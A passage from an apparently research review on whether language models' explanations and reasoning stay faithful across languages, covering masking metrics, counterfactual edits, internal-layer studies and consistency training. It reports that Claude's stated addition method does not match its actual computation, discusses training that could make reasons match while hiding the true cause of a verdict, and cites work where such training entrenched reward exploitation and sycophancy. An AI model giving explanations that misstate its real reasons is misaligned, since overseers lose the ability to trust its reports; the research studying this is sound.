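A sentence full of blanks is also unlike most of the text a model learned from. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, point out that a model probably doesn't process such a sentence the way it processed the original, so its new label may be weak evidence of how it reached the first one. For example, when most of an e-SNLI question is missing, "neither" is a sensible answer whatever the model originally relied on.

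Zhao and Aletras tested the standard scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, by comparing words that established methods had identified as important to a classifier with words chosen at random. The identified words scored better than the random ones in only 39% of comparisons on comprehensiveness and 35% on sufficiency, with ties counting as failures. Hiding words partially, in proportion to their estimated importance, raised these figures to 53% and 46%. The classifiers were older and smaller than Qwen and Llama, so the percentages may not carry over to those models, but they are a reason not to treat either score as a direct measure of faithfulness.

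Their versions of the scores are also more sensitive than Banerjee and colleagues' because they measure how far the probability of the original label falls, which detects changes too small to alter the label. They average over evidence of five fixed lengths, from 1% to 50% of the text, and scale the result against a blank input. Similar adjustments would make the English and Hindi conditions easier to compare, because neither could score higher just by quoting more text or by having labels that stay the same when the input is blank.

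### Agreement with human annotators

Span agreement also has problems, especially on e-SNLI. The e-SNLI annotators explained their answers in sentences, so Banerjee and colleagues translated the explanations and treated any word that also appeared in the question as human evidence. In the Hindi umbrella example, that evidence includes the word for "therefore". In the Arabic version, the explanation uses a noun for rain and the question uses a verb, so the word for rain doesn't count. The share of explanation words that matched the question was 72% in English but only 47% in Arabic.

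These faults affect both reporting languages, since the human evidence is the same for both. They make the scores noisier without obviously favouring English.

Bilingual raters judged how convincing the written explanations were, as a check on whether span agreement reflects plausibility. Their ratings correlated with span agreement at 0.67. But the paper doesn't give the average rating for each reporting language, which would have shown directly whether people found the English explanations more convincing.

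Even within one language, evidence that matches a person's choice may fail the masking tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) questions whether human-chosen evidence scores well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, since a model may rely on different words. In Banerjee and colleagues' case about Cairo, the annotator marked a long passage that included Egypt's location, while Qwen quoted only the phrase naming the capital. Span agreement was 0.33, but hiding Qwen's phrase changed the label.

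Brandl and Eberle (2024) also compared human annotations with the evidence that models pick out of a text. They evaluated that evidence for plausibility and faithfulness, and for sentiment labels they included Danish and Italian translations as well as English texts. Their study compares texts in different languages, whereas Banerjee and colleagues kept each text the same and changed only the language of the explanation.

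### The explanation itself

None of the three scores measures the written explanation. A model could quote the right words from the bank customer's message but wrongly tell the support team that the transaction had failed, and it would get the same scores as if it had described the problem correctly. So although Banerjee and colleagues describe English explanations as loosely anchored to the decision, they measured only the quotations that came with them.

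A bilingual reader could compare the explanation with the customer's message to catch errors in content. To test whether the explanation reflects the model's actual reason for the decision, a researcher could change the fact it cites, for instance by editing the message to say that the money arrived, and see whether the decision changes.

Banerjee and colleagues recommend checking explanations in the input language and treating English ones as summaries. Treating them as summaries is sensible even if labels did become steadier, because the bank example shows that a summary can lose the detail that matters. A reviewer who can't read Hindi could request a Hindi explanation and have it translated. The model would then choose its evidence under the Hindi instruction, but the translation could introduce errors, and the study didn't try this. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model rewriting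 a technical explanation for non-experts may similarly leave things out or invent causes, so they recommend a separate step to verify the result.

### Explaining a decision by changing the input

A model can also explain a decision by showing what would have changed it. For the hotel review, it might replace "filthy" with "spotless" and "rude" with "friendly". Researchers call the edited text a counterfactual explanation. They can test it by asking the model to label the edited text, which is a complete sentence instead of one with blanks. A good counterfactual changes the label with as few edits as possible.

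Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, asked four open models to edit sentences in seven languages so that the topic label the model itself gave each sentence would change. With ordinary prompting, the edits changed the label in 50% to 81% of cases on average, depending on the model and the set of sentences.

English edits had the highest success rate in only one of the eight combinations of model and question set. The widest gap was for Qwen3-8B on Bible verses, where 56% of the English edits changed the label but only 11% of the Swahili ones did. Models sometimes returned a Swahili sentence unchanged, so part of this gap probably comes from models failing to do the task.

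The models could also edit an English version and translate the result into the target language. This changed the label more often than editing the target-language text directly, but the number of character changes often exceeded the length of the original text. Most of the extra changes came from the translation, and when nearly every word is different, a new label doesn't show which words mattered.

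Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found much the same with larger models in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026). On Swahili questions about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.3 70B changed the label 34% of the time by editing directly and 45% of the time by going through English. Going through English also lowered the similarity between the original and edited texts from 0.89 to 0.34. These edits were meant to explain the decisions of a separate, smaller classifier, so unlike those in *MACRO*, they can't show whether a model understands its own decisions.

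Both studies also compared the edited sentences across languages. In the larger-model study, the English, German and Spanish versions were the most alike, while the Arabic and Swahili versions differed more. In *MACRO*, the Swahili versions again differed more from the others. After the models were trained to change labels with few edits, their sentences became more similar for every pair of languages on one of the two question sets, although the training didn't reward this similarity.

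This similarity score compares whole sentences, including the words the model left unchanged, so it can be high even when the edits differ. It may also be low for Swahili because the encoder handles Swahili poorly. Comparing only the replaced words would show more directly whether a model treats the same words as decisive in each language.

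## What measurements inside the model show

The experiments described so far changed the text a model reads and checked whether its answer changed. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine the numbers it computes between the question and the answer. On short tasks, these numbers are often similar across languages, especially midway through the computation. Shared processing would explain how a model can reach the same decision in two languages but word its reasons differently. However, researchers disagree about how closely the shared processing is tied to English, and they have rarely compared it with the reasons a model states.

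### Reading the layers

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each one as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The list passes through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest version of Llama 2 and 80 in the largest), and each layer adds to it:

activations after layer *j* = activations after layer *j* − 1 + update from layer *j*

After the last layer, the model converts the activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

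The list has the same length after every layer, so researchers can apply the final conversion early and see which token the model would favour if it stopped there. This method is called the logit lens because the scores are called logits. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues used it on Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), with prompts such as a request for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". The prompt contained no English, but the intermediate layers gave "flower", and the Chinese word overtook it only near the final layer.

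*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that researchers may be able to decode information that the model never uses. Interventions therefore give stronger evidence of what the model uses. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model writes. For example, subtracting the activations for "hate" from those for "love" gives a direction that should make the text mention love more often. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one prompt into the model's run on another and see how the output changes.

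### Evidence that models work in English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four open models write 720 sentences each. They used the logit lens to look for the English equivalents of the French, German, Dutch and Mandarin words. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a calm lake, the words for water, lake and sun appeared in English in the intermediate layers, but grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not.

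For Mandarin, the share of words that appeared first in English ranged from 41% in Aya-23, whose training covered 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma 2. Some matches in the other languages mean little because words such as "water" are spelled the same in Dutch and English.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards particular topics, using directions computed from sentences in each language. English directions worked best, even when the prompt and output were in another language. They argue that if the models' representations weren't tied to a particular language, directions from every language would have worked about equally well. But these models learned mostly from English text, so their English directions may simply be more precise.

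In another experiment, the researchers blended a model's activations for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Dutch. Blending hardly hurt accuracy, which generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages, and the models tended to answer in English. This tendency supports an English bias, but the small effect on accuracy suggests that the models represent the fact largely separately from the language.

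### A shared form that only looks English

The logit lens can output only tokens. If the middle layers represent the concept of a flower in a form that belongs to no language, the lens will still output the nearest word, which will often be "flower" in a model trained mostly on English. Wendler and colleagues favour a similar explanation, suggesting that Llama 2 works in a concept space closer to English than to other languages, rather than literally translating the question into English.

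In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked two models factual questions in Chinese. In Llama 2, trained on about 90% English text, the later middle layers decoded mostly into English. In BLOOM, trained on about 31% English text, those layers decoded into a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found that shared representations can form even when English does not dominate the training data.

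Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to separate concepts from languages. In one experiment, they asked Llama 2 to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese and copied in activations from a prompt that asked it to translate "book" from German into Italian. When they patched any of the first 12 layers, the model still produced the Chinese word for lemon. Patching slightly later layers produced the Italian word for lemon, and patching the second half produced the Italian word for book. The output language could therefore change while the concept stayed the same.

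They then averaged the activations for one concept across several languages and had the model translate the result. Translation improved, whereas it should have got worse if each language had its own version of the concept. This is good evidence for a shared concept, but it doesn't rule out an English bias, because averaging representations that all lean towards English would probably work too.

The choice of measurement also affects how English a model looks. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same activations:

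| Method | How it assigns a language | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Decodes the activations into words | Favours English words |
| Tuned lens | Learns a correction for each layer that predicts the final output, then decodes | May hide an English stage |
| Geometric probe | Learns where text in each language usually lies, then finds the best match | May favour the language of the prompt |

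The logit lens gave much more weight to English than the other two methods did, which favoured the languages of the task. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which method, if any, best reflects the model's computation.

Patching suggests a compromise in which English is a default output language, separate from the content. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the activations at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer at which each change first took effect:

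| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content of the sentence carries over | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Output switches between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Gemma, the switch to English worked equally well when the copied activations came from an unrelated sentence, so whatever caused the switch contained no information about the sentence's content. One layer later, activations from the matching sentence improved the translation, while those from an unrelated sentence made it worse.

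The order of these stages seems to depend on the task. In Dumas and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 selected the language, Italian, before the concept. In the newer study, the content came before the language for most non-English languages. Dumas and colleagues also mention parallel work on factual questions in which the concept came first.

Some evidence points away from a shared representation. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the logit-lens predictions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for English and Swahili prompts. The predictions diverged steadily through the layers, whereas a shared representation would, according to the paper, produce a sudden split at the end. But English and Swahili answers use different words, so word predictions could diverge gradually even if both began from the same concept.

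It is also unclear how much the internal language matters for performance. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested the hypothesis that accuracy falls as the internal language becomes less stable, using background text in various languages to disturb it. On questions about geography and culture, the correlations between instability and accuracy ranged from −0.97 to 0.98. Each came from only five measurements, so they provide little support for the hypothesis.

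### Tracing features in Claude

Circuit tracing gives a more detailed picture than the logit lens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. They trained a second model to approximate Haiku using 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of opposites. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer.

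When Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. A graph of the approximate model is only a hypothesis about the real one, so researchers tested it by replacing the Texas features in Claude with California features, and Claude then answered Sacramento.

Researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Mostly the same features represented smallness and opposites in all three languages, and these activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the prompt's language and selected the word for "large" in that language. Of the 27 features in the groups shared across languages, 20 were active in all three, although only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified graphs of the model's computation.

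Interventions supported this account. When researchers replaced the features for opposites with synonym features taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in the language of the question. The synonym features had to be set to six times their natural strength, which pushed the model well outside its normal operation.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the features active in paragraphs with those active in their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, so studies of small open models may underestimate the overlap in larger ones.

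English still had an advantage. The shared features for largeness generally had a stronger direct effect on the English word, while other languages depended more on additional language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is the default output. This agrees well with Qian and Scherrer's results, which came from different models and a different method. However, Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are cases where it worked.

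### An explanation that doesn't match the computation

The same study compared a stated reason with the computation behind an answer. Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before.

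The explanation is partly right, since Claude did combine the 6 and the 9. But the explanation also includes carrying the 1 and adding the tens exactly, while the graph instead contains a rough estimate of the whole sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

They ran this example only in English. Schools in many countries teach the same method, so Claude's explanation could well be a stock one that it would also give in French or Chinese. The result may not extend to longer calculations in a reasoning trace, where the model can use the intermediate results it has written down.

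### How early the answer is available

Liu and colleagues, who cut reasoning traces short in 11 languages, also averaged accuracy over all the cutting points, from no trace to the full trace. A high average means that the model can often answer correctly before it has finished reasoning:

| | English | Chinese | Thai | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, R1-Qwen-7B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
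| School maths, R1-Qwen-32B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Competition maths, R1-Qwen-32B | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The larger model did better in every language, but Telugu and Swahili remained far behind.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models depend more on fully written reasoning in languages with little training text, but their figures also allow another reading. When the 32-billion-parameter model answers a school maths problem correctly from a partial trace, it is no more likely in Swahili than in English to have already written the answer down. Dividing their score for answers that don't yet appear in the trace by the average accuracy gives the share of correct answers that the model couldn't have copied. This share is about 71% in English, 77% in Telugu and 79% in Swahili.

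Liu and colleagues checked whether the internal path was also similar by using the logit lens to follow the rank of the right answer through the layers. For a given model, the curves had nearly the same shape in all 11 languages. However, the answers were numbers, which are identical in every language, so the model never had to turn a concept into a French or Telugu word, a step at which languages might differ.

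Liu and colleagues also compared the activations in each language with those for the same problem in English. The similarity was higher for languages with a lot of training text, including Chinese and Russian, than for Japanese or Telugu. For German, it was nearly as high when the model got the problem wrong as when it got it right, but for Thai it was higher when the model was right. They take this as evidence of an English-centred path, which languages with less training text follow less closely.

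Similar activations don't necessarily mean similar reasoning, though. In Llama 2's early layers, Wang and colleagues found that questions about the capitals of two different countries produced activations nearly as similar as two versions of the same question. Activations for the same fact were distinctly more similar only from about layer 12. Comparing each Thai problem with a different English problem would show how much of the similarity comes from working on the same problem.

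### Where factual answers diverge

Wang and colleagues looked for where a model goes wrong when it knows a fact in English but answers incorrectly in another language. When they asked Llama 2 for the capital of Canada in Chinese, the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the intermediate layers, but the model answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. They found the same pattern on average across 12 languages, with the right answer rising in the middle layers and a wrong one overtaking it in the last few, as the model moved to the language of the question.

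To test this, they replaced the last few layers with a simple linear function, fitted separately for each language to cases the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM. The late layers therefore cause some errors. But the gains amount to only about 15% of each model's errors, so either the replacement corrects late-layer errors poorly or most errors start in earlier layers.

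*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found more direct evidence of earlier errors. The study used the logit lens on Llama 3.2 3B, which answered only 21.3% of the factual questions correctly. In 21.7% of the wrong cases, the right answer appeared in English in the intermediate layers, but the model failed to convert it to the target language. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never became the top prediction. The two studies are compatible, because Wang and colleagues concentrated on facts that the model got right in English, while the 78.3% must include many facts that the model didn't know in any language.

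Lu and colleagues partly repaired both kinds of error by steering. The model translated 56.1% of the answers correctly when asked directly, so it often had the vocabulary it needed. After they added a direction taken from translation prompts, 68% of correct English intermediate answers became correct final answers, up from about 40%. A second direction, taken from prompts with worked examples, strengthened the earlier recall stage. Together, the two directions raised accuracy by an average of 19 points.

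Errors can start even earlier, with the names in the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* that a model may fail to connect a name in one language with the same name in another. When they added the subject's English name to prompts in other languages, both accuracy and consistency improved substantially.

The logit lens can also miss errors if researchers track only the first token of an answer, as many do. In Chinese, the words for South America and Antarctica begin with the same character. Wang and colleagues found that BLOOM placed an Antarctic mountain in South America. Checking only the first token would have counted this answer as correct, so they judged the final answers in full.

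### From single words to reasons

If a model chooses an answer in layers shared across languages and puts it into words afterwards, its traces in two languages can differ in layout and emphasis while the decision stays the same. This fits the step-level differences that Sun and colleagues found between correct traces. But a trace may be hundreds of tokens long, and the model runs through all its layers again for each token, using what it has already written. A small difference in wording near the start could therefore lead to a different argument later, even if the middle layers process both languages the same way at every step.

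Training a model to reason in another language may change little outside the final layers. Jinnai compared the model trained to reason in Japanese with Swallow, another model adapted to Japanese. The logit lens gave similar results for both in most layers. In the last few, Jinnai's model moved towards non-English tokens and Swallow towards English ones. Jinnai calls this evidence suggestive, since it involves no intervention. It also can't show whether the two models' traces gave the same reasons.

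Late, language-specific steps could plausibly cause flips when the answer is a word in the language of the question, such as the Chinese for Ottawa, but are less likely to do so when the answer is an option letter. Qian and Scherrer also patched Gemma on 943 multiple-choice reading questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying layer 17 activations from the successful run into the failing one raised accuracy to 71%, while copying activations from a different question left it near chance. The later layers of the failing run could apparently turn the right content into the right letter, so most of these errors probably arose in earlier layers.

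Moral verdicts probably resemble option letters more than place names, because the model chooses between a few fixed judgements. Li and colleagues found that verdicts became more lenient on average when models reasoned in Chinese. Occasional trouble finding the right word wouldn't obviously cause that shift.

Most of this internal evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and from answers of a single word, number or letter. Researchers have rarely compared a stated reason with the computation behind the same answer, as they did for Claude's addition. The same could be done for a moral explanation. In the paternity case, a researcher could find a direction in the model's activations for family loyalty, subtract it while the model reasons in Chinese, and see whether the model still sides with the parents. If it did, loyalty might still have influenced the verdict,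 because the direction might have missed part of how the model represents loyalty.

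## Whether reasons should match, and training models to agree

A model that answers a question differently in different languages is making a mistake only if the right answer is the same in all of them. The sum of two numbers doesn't depend on the language, and neither does whether two drugs interact dangerously. But the right advice on cancer screening can depend on the country, because national guidelines differ. Anyone who trains a model to agree across languages therefore has to decide first which questions should have a single answer.

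### The case for each view

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) reviews the arguments for and against consistency in medicine. The best argument for it is that the evidence about a disease doesn't depend on the patient's language, and a wrong or incomplete answer can be fatal. Some differences also look much more like worse care than like adaptation. In one study the paper cites, two models underestimated the severity of depression and gave more stigmatizing answers when prompted in Chinese, compared with English.

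The best case for adaptation is that good medical practice varies. American guidelines identify people at high risk of a fracture from osteoporosis by combining bone density with a tool that uses about ten variables. The tool in German-speaking countries uses bone density, sex, age and about 50 other variables. Bui and colleagues also describe a chatbot that advised Indian women on reproductive health in local languages. Its answers would have been worse if they had matched the English ones, but it lost marks on a benchmark built around Western norms, partly because its dietary advice didn't match an American list of fish and its breastfeeding advice left out US federal law.

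However, a user's language doesn't reliably show where they live. A medical question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Mexico. The examples above mostly support adapting to the user's country rather than their language. If the country is unclear, the model can ask or state which one it has assumed. Its reasons could then largely match across languages even where its advice differs. In every language, it would explain that the screening age depends on national guidelines, then give the age for the relevant country. Users could also see if the model had assumed the wrong country.

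### What professionals prefer

Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 170 were in medicine, 121 in natural language processing (the field that develops language models) and 57 in anthropology. The survey described AI systems that answer the same medical question differently in different languages, and asked which of two opinions respondents were more inclined to support. The first was that language shouldn't influence the answer, which should rest only on current scientific knowledge. The second was that language is part of a cultural identity with its own concepts of illness and health, so the answer should refer to medical practice in the language's culture.

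Among medical respondents, 57% in the US favoured adaptation, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Only the German figure is clearly different from an even split, though the gap between Germany and the US is also unlikely to be due to chance. Bui and colleagues suggest that American medicine pays more attention to cultural differences. The three countries rank in the same order by share of medical papers on cultural topics, but three countries are too few to establish the link. Averaged over the three countries, about 39% of the language-processing respondents and 81% of the anthropologists favoured adaptation.

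The two options also combine several questions. A German doctor may want German guidelines for patients in Germany but reject the idea that the language of the question should determine which guidelines a model uses. Of the 44 relevant comments, 13 favoured keeping the medical content the same and adapting how it is communicated, which was the most common view. Another eight pointed out that language isn't the same as culture. The medical group also included more than practising doctors, since some members gave graduation years as late as 2030. The survey is good evidence that professionals disagree, but it provides little information about which medical questions they would want a model to answer the same way everywhere. It also covered only answers, so it can't show whether people would accept different reasons for the same advice.

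Bui and colleagues then had 11 open models answer the survey while playing the same professional and national roles. In medical roles, the models chose consistency 83.6% of the time, compared with 53.7% of the human respondents. The models also reversed the national difference seen in the human responses. In the published counts for English prompts, they chose consistency 96% of the time as American medical professionals and 81% as German or Spanish ones.

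The models' answers about whether language should matter depended on the language used. With no assigned role, Aya Expanse 32B chose adaptation all 20 times in English and all 20 times in German, but consistency all 20 times in Spanish.

### Rewarding agreement without correct answers

School maths problems are a natural place to try training for consistency, because the right number is the same everywhere. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, used 1,000 English problems without their answers. The model translates each problem into other languages itself and writes 32 solutions in each language. A program then extracts the final number from every solution and counts how often each number appears across all the languages. Each solution earns

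reward = log(share of all solutions that end in the same number)

Suppose that 60% of the solutions end in 18 and 10% end in 26. A solution that ends in 18 gets a reward of log 0.6 = −0.51, and one that ends in 26 gets log 0.1 = −2.30. Reinforcement learning then makes the solutions with higher rewards more likely, so the model learns to answer 18 in Telugu even if most of the Telugu solutions end in 26. The method doesn't check whether 18 is right, so it depends on right answers being more common than any particular wrong one.

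Accuracy rose substantially on the MGSM maths problems. These are averages over 11 languages for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| | Before training, one answer | Before training, most common of 32 answers | After training, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 33.1% | 37.7% | 40.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | 44.2% | 50.8% | 59.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 55.2% | 61.3% | 76.9% |

The middle column shows how much a model could gain by always giving its most common answer in each language. Training produced larger gains at every model size. When Elhady and colleagues rewarded agreement only within each language, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 points instead of about 15, so most of the larger gain came from the other languages. Training models to match the English answers alone worked slightly better than training them to match the pooled answers.

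Better reasoning may not explain all of the gains. Before training, the largest model solved 75% of the problems in Spanish but, surprisingly, only 49% in French. Another method in the same paper, which trained the model only on English reasoning, raised the French score to 80%. The model could presumably already solve many of the French problems, at least by thinking in English, and some of the improvement may come simply from a change in how it presents its answers. Training also didn't always help in languages the model was weak in. In Swahili, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 19.8% to 17.6%.

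In the 7-billion-parameter model, agreement rose both within and between languages, and remained higher within them. However, the score for agreement between languages can overstate it. For each language, the score takes whichever of the 32 answers is most common in the other languages and measures its share there. If just one Telugu solution ends in 18, and 90% of the solutions in other languages do too, Telugu scores 0.9. An increase may therefore mainly reflect the other languages becoming more consistent with one another.

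Elhady and colleagues print one of the trained model's Spanish solutions, which reasons in Spanish, but they compare only final answers across languages. Two solutions that reach 18 in different ways earn the same reward, so the training gives the model no direct incentive to make its reasons match. Sun and colleagues' scores for the content and order of steps could show whether the reasons became more alike anyway.

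### Which language gives way

If a model's answers differ between two languages, training can move the answers in either language towards those in the other. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) control this directly in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*. Their method multiplies the probabilities that the model gives each answer in the two languages, rescales the products to add up to 1, and trains the model towards the resulting probabilities. Suppose the model gives options A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in English, but 0.4 and 0.6 in Swahili. The products are 0.36 and 0.06, so the target in both languages is 86% for A and 14% for B.

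The English answer prevails in this example because the model is more confident in English, whether or not A is right. Favoring the more confident answer often helps, since models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. When the five models whose results the paper highlights were trained on 12 languages without being given correct answers, their consistency, measured by RankC, rose by 2.7 to 10.6 points. Average accuracy also rose in all five, both in English and in the other languages.

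Swahili was harder, because many of the models were close to guessing in it. Liu, Qi and colleagues tried three settings for how much each language should follow the other:

| | RankC (49.4 before training) | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English mostly follows Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Both follow each other equally | 59.2 | −4.8 points | +2.3 points |
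| Swahili mostly follows English | 56.6 | slight rise | +4.2 points |

The setting with the highest consistency was the worst for accuracy, and its model lost almost 12 points in English. A developer who chose between these models by consistency alone would pick that one.

### Agreement on cultural questions

Many everyday questions have no single right answer, but the answer may still depend on who is asking. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, give the example of a model that is told its user is British, but answers a question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. They count this as a failure to follow instructions, because the language of the question overrides what the model was told about the user's culture.

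One way to reduce differences between languages is to train a model on its own most common answers. The model answers each multiple-choice question in eight languages. If it chooses one option more often than any other, and in at least two languages, it is trained to prefer that option in all eight. Agreement between languages, corrected for chance, rose by 0.07 to 0.10 in three open models. In Gemma 2 27B, for example, it rose from 0.581 to 0.658.

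A model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language is perfectly consistent, but it ignores the user's nationality. Resck and colleagues therefore also checked whether answers matched the nationality the model had been given. After training, the share of matching answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.9% to 43.1%, and its accuracy on questions about the countries in the training data fell from 69.8% to 62.0%. A softer version of the voting rule recovered most of both losses. The other two models changed much less.

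Resck and colleagues and Liu, Qi and colleagues both warn that training models to agree across languages could erase legitimate cultural differences. Resck and colleagues recommend it only when the user's culture is explicit. But their training also raised agreement when the prompt gave no nationality, and they say adapting to the language is often appropriate in that case. Developers therefore can't easily limit the effect to the cases where they want it.

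### Rewarding matching reasons

Other researchers reward agreement in the reasoning itself. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a method called MAPO was already doing this in 2024. A more recent example is M-Thinker, which Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Think Natively*. They trained small models on maths problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. For each problem, they also picked an English trace in which the same model had reached the right answer. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then scored how far the intermediate results in the two traces overlapped, from 0 to 1. If a response is in the right language and format,

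reward = correctness × (1 + overlap)

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with an overlap of 0.7 earns 1.7, and a wrong answer earns nothing however closely its trace follows the English. Unlike the method of Elhady and colleagues, this one needs the correct answers.

With the overlap reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave a correct answer, entirely in the right language, 36.9% of the time over ten languages, compared with 34.4% without it. When a smaller model scored the overlap, the figure was only 32.9%. Matching the English reasoning can therefore help a little, if the model scoring the overlap is good enough. But Zhang and colleagues evaluated accuracy and language, which don't show whether the model's answers depend on the reasons it has learned to write.

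### Matching reasons that are no more faithful

A reward for overlap depends only on the text of the traces, so a model can earn it by learning to write the usual English steps in Thai, even if it reaches its Thai answer some other way.

Such a reward could make the reasons less faithful. Suppose a model excuses a homeowner who imposes strict rules on guests, and its verdict depends on property rights when it answers in English and on family loyalty when it answers in Chinese. Its traces accurately give these reasons. Training the Chinese trace to match the English one could teach the model to cite property rights in both languages while loyalty still decides the Chinese verdict. A bilingual reader could then no longer tell from the traces that the two verdicts had different causes.

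Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) accept part of this objection, although they argue in *Position* that developers should train models for many kinds of consistency. They acknowledge that consistent behaviour or explanations don't guarantee honesty. Consistency training can also reinforce faults that a model already shows consistently. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested it on models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits. The training reduced some of these habits, such as exploiting flaws in a reward, but strengthened others, especially telling users what they want to hear.

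To detect whether training makes reasons match without making them more faithful, a researcher would need two kinds of measurement in each language, before and after training. Sun and colleagues' scores would show whether the traces had become more alike. For the second measurement, the researcher could use a test described by Pres and colleagues, which alters whatever the trace presents as decisive and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose a model says in both English and Hindi that a drug is unsafe because the patient has kidney disease. The researcher can give the patient healthy kidneys in both versions. If the model now calls the drug safe in English but still unsafe in Hindi, the kidney disease wasn't the whole reason in Hindi. If training raises the matching scores but the answers change no more often than before in such tests, the reasons match better but are no more faithful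 by this test.

Damaging the trace is another option, but it needs a control. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model for depending on its reasoning and found no measurable improvement in faithfulness. One likely explanation is that a model can come to depend on having some text in place of the reasoning, whatever it says. Replacing the trace with meaningless filler controls for this by showing how much of the effect comes from having any text there. The same control would improve Ki and colleagues' comparison of a model's confidence in its answer with and without the trace, which they used alongside their scores for resemblance to English. *Why2Speak* also found larger differences between repeated training runs than between types of reward, so comparing one trained model with one untrained model isn't enough.

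Greater accuracy also complicates the comparison. A model that learns more facts in Yoruba may rely less on its Yoruba traces, as Resck and colleagues found for knowledge questions in English, even if those traces are as accurate as before. Questions the model could already answer without a trace therefore need a separate test.
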